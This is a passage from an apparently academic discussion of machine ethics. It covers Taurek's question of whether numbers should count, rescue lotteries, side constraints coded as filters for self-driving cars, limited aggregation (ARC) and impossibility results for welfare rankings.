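All these rules are easy to apply to a short list of options, but harder to apply when a robot plans a long series of actions, because it may not know all its options. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, studied how hard it is to check whether a plan is permissible under several moral principles. In their model, a situation is a set of facts, each with a utility, and actions change some of the facts. A plan is permissible under the utilitarian principle if no reachable situation has a higher total utility than the one the plan ends in.

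They proved that checking this is *PSPACE-complete*. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, though the time may grow much faster. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any PSPACE-complete problem, and finding one would also prove that P equals NP.

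The problem can be solved with limited memory, because a program can look for a better situation and search for a way to reach it while storing only the current state and a little bookkeeping. To show that the problem is also as hard as any in PSPACE, Lindner and colleagues take an arbitrary planning puzzle, a type of problem already known to be that hard, and add two good facts worth 1 each. One action brings about the first fact at any time, and another brings about the second only after the robot has solved the puzzle. A plan with only the first action has a utility of 1, and it is permissible exactly when the puzzle has no solution. Anyone who could check this plan quickly could therefore quickly tell whether any given planning puzzle has a solution.

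Checking whether a plan is Pareto efficient is at least as hard as the utilitarian check, so the difficulty does not come from adding up utilities. The same construction shows this if the two facts benefit different people, because a situation with both facts then dominates a situation with only the first. Checking that a plan obeys a ban on certain types of action takes polynomial time, because it only requires looking at each step. Checking that a plan does no avoidable harm, or that it satisfies the principle of double effect, is co-NP-complete. This is no harder than the utilitarian check and probably easier, but no polynomial-time method is known for it.

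A short menu avoids the difficulty because somebody has already listed the alternatives. With $m$ options and $n$ people, the utilitarian rule needs about $m \times n$ additions, and leximin needs little more than sorting $m$ lists. By comparison, thirty facts that can each be true or false allow more than a billion situations. However, a short menu supports a weaker conclusion, because the vehicle can establish that A has the fewest expected deaths of its three options but cannot rule out a better manoeuvre that was not on the menu.

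## Whether the number of people saved should count

Most of the rules above would let one person die to save five others. Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denied that the greater number is a reason to do so. In his main example, from the philosopher Philippa Foot, six people will die without a drug. One needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs only a fifth of it. If all six were strangers to him, Taurek would toss a coin, and he would do the same if there were fifty people instead of five.

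### Worse for whom?

Suppose the drug belongs to David. The five could tell him that five deaths are worse than one, but David could ask, "Worse for whom?" His own death is worse for him, and each of the five can say the same about hers. Each of them would lose only her own life, whether or not the other four died too.

Taurek contrasts saving people with saving objects. If a fire threatened six equally valuable objects, he would rescue the five in one room rather than the one in another, because together the five are worth more to him. But he cares about a person's death because of what that person loses, and he sees no reason to add one person's loss to another's.

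A second argument starts from most people's view that David may use his own drug to save himself. Taurek infers that if a friend of David's owned the drug, the friend would also be allowed to give it to him. If so, nobody has a duty to save the five unless something like a contract creates one.

Parfit replies in *Innumerate Ethics* (1978) that David may keep the drug because the life at stake is his own, and that this permission doesn't extend to other people. Even if a man may save his own arm rather than a stranger's life, it doesn't follow that a bystander who could save either without losing anything herself may choose the arm. Taurek accepted that she may, but few people would agree. Taurek's second argument is also of little use for machines, which have no lives or friends of their own. An owner might say that her car acts on her behalf, but nobody could say that of a formula that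 ranks transplant patients.

Taurek's argument about sums does apply to machines. Parfit answers it by starting with one person, who might judge that fifty mild headaches over her life would be worse than one migraine. The headaches would involve more suffering in total, although she would never feel all fifty at once. If fifty people have one headache each, the total is about the same. Taurek is right that nobody feels this total, but the person with fifty headaches never feels hers either.

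Parfit also thinks that the argument behind "Worse for whom?" proves too much. Taurek suggests that an outcome can be worse for particular people but not simply worse. If so, and if the only moral reason to prevent an outcome is that it is simply worse, we have no moral reason to prevent even an outcome that is worse for everyone.

Taurek could grant that five deaths involve more loss than one and still deny that the extra loss matters morally. He would then have to say that a million deaths are no worse than one, which Parfit finds hard to believe. Taurek also argues that tossing a coin to decide between saving the one and saving the five shows equal concern for all six people. Parfit replies, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more," and so thinks equal concern favours saving the five.

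### Letting an extra person break the tie

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon tried to justify saving the greater number without adding up losses. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek*, illustrates their argument with a rescuer who can save either Alan or both Bob and Christine. Without Christine, Alan's and Bob's claims would balance, and the rescuer could save either man. If the rescuer may still save either side when Christine is there, Christine can complain that her life has made no difference. So her claim has to break the tie. With one person against five, the one person's claim balances one of the five, and the other four break the tie.

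Doggett answers that Christine makes a difference even on Taurek's view, because the rescuer may now save Christine, and must do so if she saves Bob. Later arrivals make no more difference than this on Kamm and Scanlon's own view. If a fourth person joins Bob and Christine, the rescuer must still help the same side, but with one more person to take aboard. Steuwer, in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, adds that a lottery could take account of Christine by giving her side better odds. The complaint therefore shows at most that Christine must make some difference, not that she must decide the outcome.

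Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, raised a different objection. As Brooks (2002) reports it in *Saving the Greatest Number*, Christine's claim would only tie with Alan's on its own, and it tips the balance only in combination with Bob's. This is awkward for Scanlon, whose contractualism allows people to object only on their own behalf. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, quotes Scanlon's later remark that the part of his book on this question was the least satisfactory.

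Steuwer's defence is that matching differs from adding. A host who sees somebody left standing can tell that there are more guests than chairs without counting either. In the same way, a rescuer can pair off equal claims and act on whichever is left over. This avoids totals but doesn't fully answer Otsuka, since Christine's claim is left over only because Bob's is already paired with Alan's.

Matching also needs a limit on what may break a tie. Few people think that curing someone's sore throat should decide which of two others lives. Bourguignon and Mossé (2025) argue in *How to count sore throats* that this would be wrong because it would force one of the two to give up a fair 50% chance of living. But Alan gives up the same chance when Christine breaks the tie, so their explanation works only if her loss is large enough to justify taking that chance from him.

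### Hirose's argument from impartiality

Iwao Hirose's argument compares outcomes instead of claims. It is the swap argument behind Suppes-Sen dominance, applied here to three people:

| Outcome | Alan | Bob | Christine |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | lives | dies | dies |
| Y | dies | lives | dies |
| Z | dies | lives | lives |

By impartiality X is as good as Y, and Z dominates Y, so Z is better than X.

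Brooks objects that the rescuer cannot bring about Y, since Bob and Christine are in the same boat. But we can rank outcomes we cannot choose. The objection is stronger if the value of an outcome depends partly on the choice that led to it. Someone who saved Bob and left Christine to drown beside him would have acted badly, which is a reason to doubt that Y is as good as X.

Lee (2016), in *Against Hirose's Argument for Saving the Greater Number*, asks why we should use impartiality for one comparison and Pareto for the other. Pareto cannot rank X and Y, and impartiality cannot rank Y and Z, so one could conclude that none of the three outcomes is comparable with the others. This seems mistaken, because two outcomes can be comparable even if a particular principle doesn't rank them. Lee's other objection is better. The Pareto test is appealing partly because a change that makes someone worse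 off never counts as an improvement. The anonymous version ignores who is who, so Alan loses this protection, and someone who accepted the original test because of it has no reason to accept the anonymous one.

Taurek could also reject the first step. He sees no reason to prefer X to Y, but it doesn't follow that they are exactly equal. Someone torn between two very different careers may stay torn even if the pay for one rises slightly. Likewise, Taurek could say that Z is better than Y but not better than X.

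Otsuka, in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, accepts that a view of this kind can be consistent but finds a contradiction in a more common one. Many people who refuse to add claims together still compare them in pairs, and help whichever person has more to gain. Suppose four people have lost the use of all their limbs, and there are three pills. One pill restores two limbs to any of the first three people, who gain nothing from a second pill. Each pill restores one limb to the fourth person.

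| Pills for the first three | Pills for the fourth | Limbs restored to the fourth | Limbs restored in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each time a pill is moved to the fourth person, he gains one limb and someone else loses two, so each row is better than the row below it. But the last row is also better than the first, because the fourth person gains three limbs and no one else loses more than two. A machine that compared the options this way would always find one better than the one it chose. Ranking the options by the total number of limbs avoids this cycle. Taurek's own view also avoids it, because he denies that a rescuer must spare the person with more to lose.

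*Numbers without aggregation* (2023), a more recent attempt, defends the view that rescuers should do what the people in danger would decide if each had an equal vote. If they all vote for themselves, the five outvote David. But drawing one of the six ballots from a hat would also give everyone an equal say, and it would sometimes save David.

### Lotteries between groups

The draw from a hat is in effect the lottery that Jens Timmermann proposed in *The individualist lottery* (2004). One of the six is selected at random and saved, along with anyone else who can share the rescue. David has a 1/6 chance of being saved, and each of the other five has a 5/6 chance, because selecting any one of them saves all five.

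| Rule | David's chance of survival | Chance for each of the five | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the five | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Draw one of the six | 1/6 | 5/6 | about 1.67 |

Over a thousand such cases, the coin would cost about two thousand more lives than saving the five, and the draw about 670 more. With $m$ people on one side and $n$ on the other, the draw saves the $n$ with probability $n/(m+n)$, so the expected number of deaths is

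$$\frac{n}{m+n}\,m + \frac{m}{m+n}\,n = \frac{2mn}{m+n}$$

With one person against $n$, the draw leads to fewer than 2 expected deaths, however large $n$ is. Always saving the larger group leads to 1, so the draw adds less than one expected death. Expected deaths from a coin toss grow without limit as $n$ increases, and reach 50.5 with one against a hundred. The draw adds more expected deaths when both groups are large. With 50 people against 100, it leads to about 67 expected deaths, compared with 50 if one always saves the hundred.

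*A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases* (Saunders 2009) appeals to fairness and Pareto optimality, and both fit Timmermann's procedure. Every person has the same chance of selection, which seems fair. If one of the five is selected, it would be pointless to save only that person, since saving the other four too harms nobody.

Scanlon objects that if the rescuer has already given David's claim its full weight, saving the larger group isn't unfair to him, and there is no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck" by holding a lottery. A defender of lotteries can answer that David gets nothing from having his claim weighed, whereas a lottery would give him a one-in-six chance of living. Parfit concedes that David's bad luck is in a way unfair and that there is some reason to toss a coin, but he thinks the lives at stake outweigh that reason, and a coin toss would only move the unfairness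 to somebody else.

The balance between saving more people and giving everyone a chance may change when the groups are nearly the same size. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* gives the example of a group of 1,000,000 and a group of 1,000,001. Compared with saving the larger group, tossing a coin adds only half an expected death, and it gives the million people in the smaller group an even chance of survival instead of none. One can therefore favour a coin toss in such cases and still think that the numbers count.

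The draw selects the passenger, the pedestrian or the cyclist, and the vehicle does what is safest for that person. The cyclist is safest under A and the pedestrian under B. The passenger is equally safe under A and C, so the vehicle would choose A for the passenger if the Pareto test breaks the tie. It would then choose A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, for about 0.68 expected deaths, compared with 0.65 under A and 0.70 for a coin toss between A and B. The cyclist and the pedestrian have the same chance of being selected, although the choice between A and B changes the cyclist's risk by only 0.05 and the pedestrian's by 0.25. Weighting the draw by what people stand to lose would correct this, but whoever set the odds would then be adding up risks again.

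### Rules that people agree on in advance

Taurek allows the numbers to count in one kind of case, which resembles the position of someone programming a machine. A volcano threatens an island with many people at the north end and a few at the south, and the captain of a coast guard ship must decide where to go first. Taurek accepts that the captain may have a duty to go north. The islanders could have agreed beforehand to save the larger group, because each wanted the best chance of rescue and none knew which end they would be at.

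The same reasoning applies to the drug. If each of the six is equally likely to be the one who needs all of it, a rule of saving the five gives each a 5/6 chance of survival, compared with about 0.72 under the draw and 0.5 under the coin. All six would choose the rule of saving the five, without having to claim that five deaths are worse than one.

This argument is limited in the same way as the case for death-minimising cars, which is weaker if some people never ride in them. If most islanders live in the north and know it, the southerners gain less from the ship and have a reason to hold out for a fairer policy or a lower contribution. Someone who always drives alone is in a similar position if cars give priority to buses. Parfit agrees that it would be unfair to charge the few for a ship that will always go to others first, but recommends that the others pay their share. Changing what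 people pay can often correct the unfairness without tossing a coin to decide who is saved.

### Rights and the separateness of persons

Otsuka traces much of the unease about adding up claims to John Rawls, who complained in *A Theory of Justice* that utilitarianism does not take the distinction between persons seriously. A person can sensibly have a painful operation now for the sake of her later health, because she is the one who benefits. But when a society makes one person suffer to help others, that person does not receive the benefit. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argued that there is no larger social being that both makes the sacrifice and enjoys the gain. He took this to support side constraints, which forbid violating a person's rights even to prevent more violations by others.

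The lack of compensation is not by itself a reason to save either David or the five, because whoever dies gets nothing in return, whether the rescuer counts heads or tosses a coin. The objection is more convincing when a rescue would take from someone something already hers, such as her safety. The objection to adding up lives is therefore separate from the objection to violating rights, as Steuwer notes. Someone might think a lifeboat should obviously go to the five and still refuse to push a man off a bridge to save them.

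Many philosophers explain this difference by saying that killing is worse than letting die. The distinction fits organ allocation, where patients who miss out die of their disease, but it is harder to apply to a car. A moving car that stays in its lane and hits five people has killed them, so a ban on killing does not settle whether it should swerve into one person on the pavement. The ban would have to distinguish people already in the car's path from people the car would newly endanger.

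Drawing on the English necessity cases, Filippo Santoni de Sio argued in 2017 that the law does not simply permit the lesser evil, partly because a bystander's right to life has more legal force than another person's need for rescue. Programming a car to systematically hit people who would not otherwise be involved therefore seemed unacceptable to him. He left open whether a car could acceptably be programmed to target another self-driving car in very specific circumstances, which are unlikely to arise soon.

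His other reason is that lives are incommensurable, which he thinks could mean three things:

- *Conceptual*: there is no objective scale on which to compare the value of one life with another.
- *Epistemic*: there may be such a scale, but people who have to make these decisions are unlikely to know enough to apply it.
- *Normative*: even if someone could measure the value of a life, each person's right to life would not depend on the result.

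These versions have different consequences for a machine. A machine can follow a rule that counts every death as one without knowing whose life is worth more. The conceptual version could be an obstacle to that rule, since Hirose's argument requires one person's survival to be exactly as good as another's. Only the normative version, which a utilitarian would reject, supports a side constraint.

### Coding a constraint as a filter

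In software, a side constraint is a filter that runs before the optimiser. Let $O$ be the set of options, $r(a)$ the risk of death that option $a$ imposes on people who were not already in danger, and $t$ the highest risk allowed. The program first forms the set of permissible options,

$$P = \{a \in O : r(a) \le t\}$$

and then chooses from $P$ by whatever rule its designers prefer, such as the fewest expected deaths. Suppose that the cyclist is the only person who was not already in danger. With a limit of 0.01, the filter removes B and C, and the vehicle chooses A even if the second step is leximin, which would otherwise have selected B. With a limit of 0.06, both A and B pass, and the choice depends on the second step.

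Unlike a heavy penalty, a filter rules out swerving into a bystander no matter how many people are in front of the car. If the program instead added a penalty equal to ten deaths for killing a bystander, swerving into one would count as eleven deaths, so the car would swerve if twelve people were in front of it. Like the German court's ban on shooting down a hijacked aircraft, a filter can even exclude an option that would be better for someone and worse for no one. Filters can also restrict information instead of manoeuvres, as in the German ban on weighing people by personal characteristics.

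Designers also have to choose a fallback for when no option passes the filter. If the brakes fail and every path endangers someone new, the program might choose the option with the smallest $r(a)$, or drop the filter and minimise deaths. The fallback therefore determines what the program does in exactly the cases for which people wanted a constraint.

### Constraints and small risks

If the limit $t$ is zero, the filter forbids nearly all driving, because almost any manoeuvre carries some risk to a bystander. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith's *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006) raises a problem for any higher limit. In its example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. On the absolutist theory, shooting him is permissible if he intends to kill the ten people but absolutely forbidden if he is innocent,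 and nobody can be sure which he is.

Suppose the theory permits shooting a skier when the chance that the skier is innocent is at most 10%. Two skiers are on separate slopes, and each has an independent 8% chance of being innocent. The theory permits shooting either one. But the chance that at least one is innocent is $1 - 0.92^2$, or about 15%, so the theory forbids shooting both.

Changing the threshold doesn't help. If each of two independent acts carries a risk exactly equal to $t$, the risk that at least one of them violates the constraint is

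$$1 - (1-t)^2 = 2t - t^2$$

which is greater than $t$ whenever $t$ is between 0 and 1. Any such threshold therefore permits some pair of acts separately and forbids them together.

A fleet of cars performs far more than two acts. In the earlier cyclist example, each pass carried a risk of one in ten million, so a filter set at one in a million would allow every pass. Over a hundred million passes, however, the cars would almost certainly kill somebody.

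The limit could apply only to single acts and ignore combinations, but it is unclear what counts as one act. Each pass is an act of the car, while releasing the software is an act of the company, which can foresee all hundred million passes. The company's decision would fail a test that each individual pass would meet.

Permission to do each of two things does not always include permission to do both. A bridge may be strong enough for either of two lorries but not for both at once, so the first lorry makes it more dangerous for the second to cross. But when the risks are independent, the first shot or pass does not make the second more dangerous.

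A company could instead limit the total risk each cyclist faces over a year. This would fit the idea that people object on their own behalf, and it would prevent many small risks from piling up on one person. But some cyclists would reach the limit by autumn. Cars would then have to keep away from them while passing others at the usual distance, although the danger of each pass was the same.

The threshold problem disappears if the program multiplies the penalty for killing a bystander by the probability of doing so. The penalty for two risky acts taken together then equals the sum of their separate penalties. But the ban is no longer absolute, because a large enough benefit to other people can outweigh any penalty.

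## When many small harms can outweigh a death

Everyone in Taurek's rescue cases stands to lose their life. Adding up losses is harder to accept when one person would lose a great deal and each of many others very little. In an example from T. M. Scanlon, which Hart (2022) quotes in *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance*, Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station during a World Cup match. Equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks, and the station can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes. The match will last at least another hour, and his injury will not get worse if the station waits. Scanlon thinks the station should free Jones at once, whether one million people are watching or a hundred million.

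The utilitarian rule gives a different answer if the audience is large enough. If missing fifteen minutes harms each viewer a hundred-thousandth as much as the shocks would harm Jones, the rule requires leaving him there whenever more than 100,000 people are watching.

The philosopher Alastair Norcross argued in 1997 that enough headaches can outweigh a death, and that most people already reason this way about speed limits. A national limit of 50 miles per hour would save many lives, while higher limits mainly let a great many people arrive sooner. Yet few people think governments are wrong to allow higher speeds. If they are right, many small conveniences can together justify some deaths.

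The comparison with Jones is inexact because higher speed limits, like death-minimising cars, may be in drivers' interest before anyone knows who will die. Nobody could give Jones that reason for leaving him in the transmitter room. But this defence doesn't cover pedestrians who never drive, and most people accept the limits anyway.

### Counting only the relevant claims

Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, describes a pair of judgements that many people share. Some number of people saved from paralysis would outweigh one person saved from death, but no number of people spared a mild headache would. Scanlon's explanation is that paralysis is serious enough to be "relevant" to death and a headache is not. Voorhoeve (2014) turned this idea into a rule called Aggregate Relevant Claims, or ARC, in *How should we aggregate competing claims?* It has five steps:

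1. List everyone whose welfare depends on the choice. Each of them has a claim to help.
2. Work out which claims compete, meaning that one cannot satisfy both.
3. Measure the strength of each claim. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off she would be without it.
4. Discard every claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim it competes with.
5. Add up the remaining claims on each side and choose the side with the larger total.

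The fourth step is based on limits to how far a person may favour herself. Most people think a woman may save herself from paralysis even if she could have saved a stranger's life instead. If so, her claim should also count when somebody else decides whom to help. But she may not let a stranger die to spare herself a headache, so she cannot complain when a third party refuses to do that for her. Voorhoeve (2017) later puts the test in terms of sympathy, so that a claim counts if one could sympathise with the person's wish to put it first.

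Other defenders of limited aggregation don't accept this rationale. Hart notes that Frances Kamm rejects the appeal to what the person with the weaker claim may prefer, and that Victor Tadros treats relevance as morally basic. A machine could at least use the rationale, since it concerns what the people affected may ask for and doesn't require the machine to have interests of its own. However, the rationale doesn't give an exact threshold.

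Suppose that a claim to avoid death has a strength of 100, paralysis 40, a broken finger 10 and a headache 1, and that a claim is relevant if it is at least 25% as strong as the strongest competing claim.

| Choice | Is the weaker claim relevant? | Totals | ARC helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 death or 3 paralyses | Yes, 40 is above 25 | 100 and 120 | the 3 facing paralysis |
| 3 paralyses or 13 broken fingers | Yes, 10 is exactly 25% of 40 | 120 and 130 | the 13 facing a broken finger |
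| 13 broken fingers or 1 death | No, 10 is below 25 | 0 and 100 | the 1 facing death |

The result in the last row would be the same with a million broken fingers. Headaches are too weak to count even against a broken finger, whereas if claims were simply added up, 101 headaches would outweigh a death.

### Why no fixed score gives these answers

The three choices form a cycle. Suppose a system gives each outcome a score $s$ and always chooses the higher one. To agree with ARC, it would need

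$$s(\text{3 paralyses}) > s(\text{1 death}), \quad s(\text{13 fingers}) > s(\text{3 paralyses}), \quad s(\text{1 death}) > s(\text{13 fingers})$$

Together these imply that the score for saving one person from death is greater than itself. This is impossible however the system calculates the score, so a system that maximises a fixed score must disagree with ARC about at least one of the three pairs.

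Training the score on examples doesn't help. A common method fits scores to pairs of options that people have ranked, so that a bigger difference in score means people are more likely to prefer the higher-scoring option. If the training data contain these three verdicts equally often, the best fit gives all three outcomes the same score. The system would then be indifferent in every case, although ARC never is.

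A designer could instead change the scores to protect the dying person, and Steuwer considers two ways to do this. The first is to treat a death as infinitely bad. No number of paralyses could then outweigh it, which rules out aggregation where most people want it. The second is to cap the total badness of each kind of harm, but then each additional victim matters less as the total approaches the cap. When $n$ is large enough, the system would choose to save $n$ people from a severe disability and one from a headache over saving $n+1$ people from the disability.

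A program can recalculate the scores for each set of options. When all three options are available, Voorhoeve compares each claim with the strongest competing claim under any of them. The broken fingers then score 0 because someone is dying, while the death scores 100 and the paralyses total 120. ARC therefore requires preventing the paralyses.

John Halstead objected in 2016 to this kind of dependence on which options are available. If the dying person is not there, ARC requires treating the 13 broken fingers. If she is there, ARC requires treating the three people facing paralysis, so her presence changes which of the other two groups gets help even though she still dies. A vehicle planner that follows ARC and discards a bad manoeuvre early to save computing time could therefore change which of the remaining manoeuvres it selects.

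Voorhoeve replies that treating broken fingers instead of saving someone's life is a different act from treating them when nobody is dying. Tomlin finds replies of this kind convincing and points out that utilitarians need something similar. Suppose one of three candidates for a prize would be miserable if she lost to a particular rival. Whether giving that rival the prize maximises happiness then depends on whether she is also a candidate.

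Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, accepts that the reply clears ARC of inconsistency but argues that ARC still gives wrong answers. In an example using the strengths above, one can save one person from death, ten people from paralysis, or nine people from paralysis and a thousand from a broken finger. In pairwise choices, the third option beats both others. It beats saving the one person from death because nine paralyses have a total strength of 360, and it beats preventing ten paralyses because the thousand broken fingers are relevant to paralysis. But when all three options are available, the death claim makes the fingers irrelevant in every comparison, so ARC prefers preventing the ten paralyses, at 400, to preventing the nine, at 360. The dying person loses either way, so it is hard to see why her claim should stop a thousand people's injuries from counting against one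 paralysis.

Mann also shows that adding an option can change the size of people's claims. Suppose one can either save a person's life or cure a million headaches. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 100, a headache reduces someone's welfare to 99. Suppose there is also a third option, under which all of these people die. If one measures claims from the worst available outcome, each headache sufferer has a claim of 99 to saving the life and 100 to curing the headaches. All of these claims are relevant, and they total 99,000,100 for saving the life and 100,000,000 for curing the headaches. Under ARC, one should therefore let the person die. Removing Pareto-dominated options first would solve this case, but the problem returns if the third option also spares one further person a headache, because no other option then dominates it.

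She proposes weighing claims between only two options at a time. A headache can then count against a serious injury but not against a death, even when all three are at stake. When these pairwise comparisons form a cycle, she chooses using more information than which option wins each pair. This avoids both problems, but one can no longer give each option a single total and choose the largest.

Somebody could also exploit the cycle, a problem that *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?* (Privitera 2017) raises for Voorhoeve's view. Suppose a hospital has assigned its staff to the dying patient, and reassigning them costs a little each time. ARC recommends moving them to the three patients facing paralysis, then to the 13 with finger injuries, and then back to the dying patient. The hospital has then paid for three reassignments and is back where it started. A planner that looks ahead may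 avoid this, although philosophers disagree about whether foresight always helps.

### Groups with different injuries

Everyone in a group had the same injury in these pairwise examples, but Tomlin shows that ARC becomes ambiguous when a group is mixed. Suppose a hospital can help either one dying patient or three patients facing paralysis, and under ARC it should help the three. Now three people with broken fingers join each group. The strongest claim competing with the broken fingers in the dying patient's group is paralysis, so they count and raise that group's total to 130. Those in the other group compete with a death, so they don't count and the total stays at 120. The hospital should now help the dying patient's group instead, even though both groups gained the same injuries.

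One could avoid this by comparing every claim with the strongest claim on either side. But suppose the hospital is about to treat 13 people with broken fingers instead of three facing paralysis, and a dying person joins the 13. Adding this patient makes the hospital treat the three instead, because the broken fingers become irrelevant and the larger group's total falls from 130 to 100.

Mann (2020), in *The Relevance View*, defends the version that compares each claim with the claims it competes against. A person with a broken finger who competes with a dying patient is in a different position from one who competes with a patient facing paralysis. If relevance depends on the competition, their claims can reasonably receive different weights. This explains the difference, but it doesn't make it much easier to accept that adding identical claims to both sides can change the decision.

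Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* restates a related objection that Joe Horton developed in 2018. With the strengths used here, suppose that Ward 1 has one dying patient and Ward 2 has 100 patients with broken fingers. The hospital helps Ward 1. Then ten patients facing paralysis arrive in Ward 1 and three arrive in Ward 2. Under some versions of limited aggregation, which match the strongest claims first, the three paralyses in Ward 2 outweigh the death in Ward 1, and the 100 broken fingers outweigh the ten paralyses. The hospital therefore switches to Ward 2, even though it already favored Ward 1 and more of the new patients arrived there. Hart agrees that this would be devastating, but a limited aggregationist can avoid it by continuing to help Ward 1.

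That leads to the other half of Horton's objection. In separate choices, ARC would prefer three paralyses to one death and 100 fingers to ten paralyses. If one combines the two winners and the two losers, the losers now win. Hart shows that no limited view can avoid this kind of reversal, because one can also divide the patients differently:

| How the choices are divided | Who wins |
|---|---|
| 1 death against 3 paralyses, and 10 paralyses against 100 fingers | Ward 2's patients, both times |
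| 1 death against 100 fingers, and 10 paralyses against 3 paralyses | Ward 1's patients, both times |

Whichever ward the hospital helps when it considers everyone together, it could divide the choice in two so that this ward's patients lose both times.

Hart thinks limited aggregationists can accept this. A football team can win even if each of its players is worse than the corresponding opponent, because players affect how well others perform. In the same way, a claim to be saved from death affects whether a broken finger counts, so combining choices can change the result. This is a reasonable explanation of the reversal, but it means that who gets help can depend on whether administrators treat two decisions as one, and a patient who loses for that reason has some cause to complain.

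Two other repairs change the rule more. Rüger (2020), in *Aggregation with Constraints*, starts from the best overall outcome and sometimes lets a very strong individual claim block it. In Tomlin's case, the group facing paralysis has the greater total both before and after the people with broken fingers join, and the three paralyses outweigh the death on their own. A rule of this kind can therefore choose the same group both times. Hart reports that Rüger accepts the awkward result that a sore throat may break a tie between two lives.

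Steuwer balances claims against each other, starting with the strongest, and lets a claim balance another only if the two are relevant to each other. A person with a strong claim can also veto counting irrelevant claims if counting them would mean she isn't saved. In Horton's case, the dying patient can veto counting the 100 fingers. That leaves one death and ten paralyses against three paralyses, so Steuwer would save Ward 1. Hart argues that Steuwer's view still faces a version of the first problem in other cases.

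The veto may also be too broad. Hart thinks that a hundred lost hands should not outweigh a death but should break a tie between two dying patients, whereas a sore throat should do neither. He suggests that a claim too weak to compete with a person's life can still compete with her *chance* of being saved. Suppose a lost hand has a strength of 20, which is below the threshold of 25 for a death. If a coin toss would give the other dying patient a half chance of being saved, her claim to that chance might have a strength of 50 and a threshold of 12.5. The lost hands would pass this lower threshold and the sore throat would not.

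These repairs answer Tomlin's cases and the first half of Horton's objection reasonably well, but they make the rule more complicated. Halstead's objection and the second half of Horton's still apply in a weaker form. They show that limited aggregation's answers depend on which options are available and how one divides them into separate choices, but not that the view contradicts itself. Mann (2026) continues to defend the view in a doctoral thesis.

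### An impossibility result for rankings

ARC can give cyclic answers because it tells one what to choose without ranking outcomes from best to worst. The economists Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*, show why an ordinary ranking has trouble following the same intuitions. The result is easiest to follow in the version by Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, which has five conditions:

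- *Weak Pareto*: an outcome is better if it is better for everyone.
- *Acyclicity*: a series of outcomes, each better than the one before, never ends with one that is worse than the first.
- *Replication invariance*: copying the whole population any number of times doesn't change how two distributions compare.
- *Minimal non-aggregative priority*: for any gain to a worst-off person, there is a loss so small that it is worth imposing on all the best-off people, however many there are.
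- *Minimal aggregation*: a small enough loss to one person is worth large enough gains to everyone else.

No ranking satisfies all five. To see why, suppose one person has a welfare of 10 and 99 others have 50, and that it would be better if the one person fell to 9 and the others rose to 90, as minimal aggregation allows. By replication invariance, the same change would also be better for 410 copies of this population, with 410 badly off and 40,590 well-off people.

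Now suppose that raising one badly off person from 9 to 9.5 is worth a loss of 0.1 to every well-off person, however many there are. If this is done for each of the 410 badly off people in turn, every step is an improvement. At the end, the badly off have 9.5 and the well-off have $90 - 410 \times 0.1 = 49$. But everyone had more in the first outcome, where the badly off had 10 and the well-off had 50, so by weak Pareto the final outcome is worse than the first, which contradicts acyclicity.

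Anyone who accepts the first three conditions must therefore reject one of the last two. Rejecting the priority condition means letting tiny gains to enough well-off people outweigh a great loss to one badly off person, as the utilitarian rule and ordinary prioritarian rules do. Rejecting minimal aggregation means that in some cases a tiny gain to one person outweighs large losses to everyone else, as under leximin. Fleurbaey and Tungodden call these two outcomes the tyranny of aggregation and the tyranny of non-aggregation.

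The usual solution is to reject replication invariance. The *geometric Gini* rule gives the best-off person's welfare a weight of 1, the next best off 2, the next 4, and so on. The worst-off person's welfare therefore has slightly more weight than everyone else's combined, so a gain to her always outweighs a loss of the same size to each of the others. The rule also allows aggregation, because a large enough gain to the others outweighs a smaller loss to her. With survival chances as welfare, the rule scores the vehicle's options at 4.50 for A, 4.85 for B and 3.95 for C, so it selects B.

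This rule, like ARC, can give a different answer when cases are combined. In an example from Fleurbaey and colleagues, it ranks welfare levels of (3, 10) above (5, 5) in a town of two people, by 16 to 15. If a second, identical town joins the first, it ranks (5, 5, 5, 5) above (3, 3, 10, 10), by 75 to 66, even though each option gives everyone the same welfare as before.

Reducing the weights more gently doesn't solve the problem in large populations. Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, considers a rule that adds up the square roots of people's welfare, giving each person about 1% less weight than the next worse-off person. Suppose a million people all have a welfare of 100. The rule would reject a change that reduced one person to 90, left 999 at 100 and raised the other 999,000 to 300.

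Sakamoto proves that, even without replication invariance, the priority condition is incompatible with a stronger form of aggregation, which requires large gains to some fixed *number* of people to outweigh a small loss to one. Aggregation is still possible if the gains have to go to a fixed *share* of the population. Sakamoto's rule combines average welfare with the total amount by which people fall below a poverty line, and adjusts the weights to the size of the population. It prevents small gains to the rich from outweighing losses to the poor, but Sakamoto admits that large gains to many people can still outweigh a terrible loss to one. A health service using such a rule would also have to revise its weights as it took on more patients.

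### Small risks taken many times

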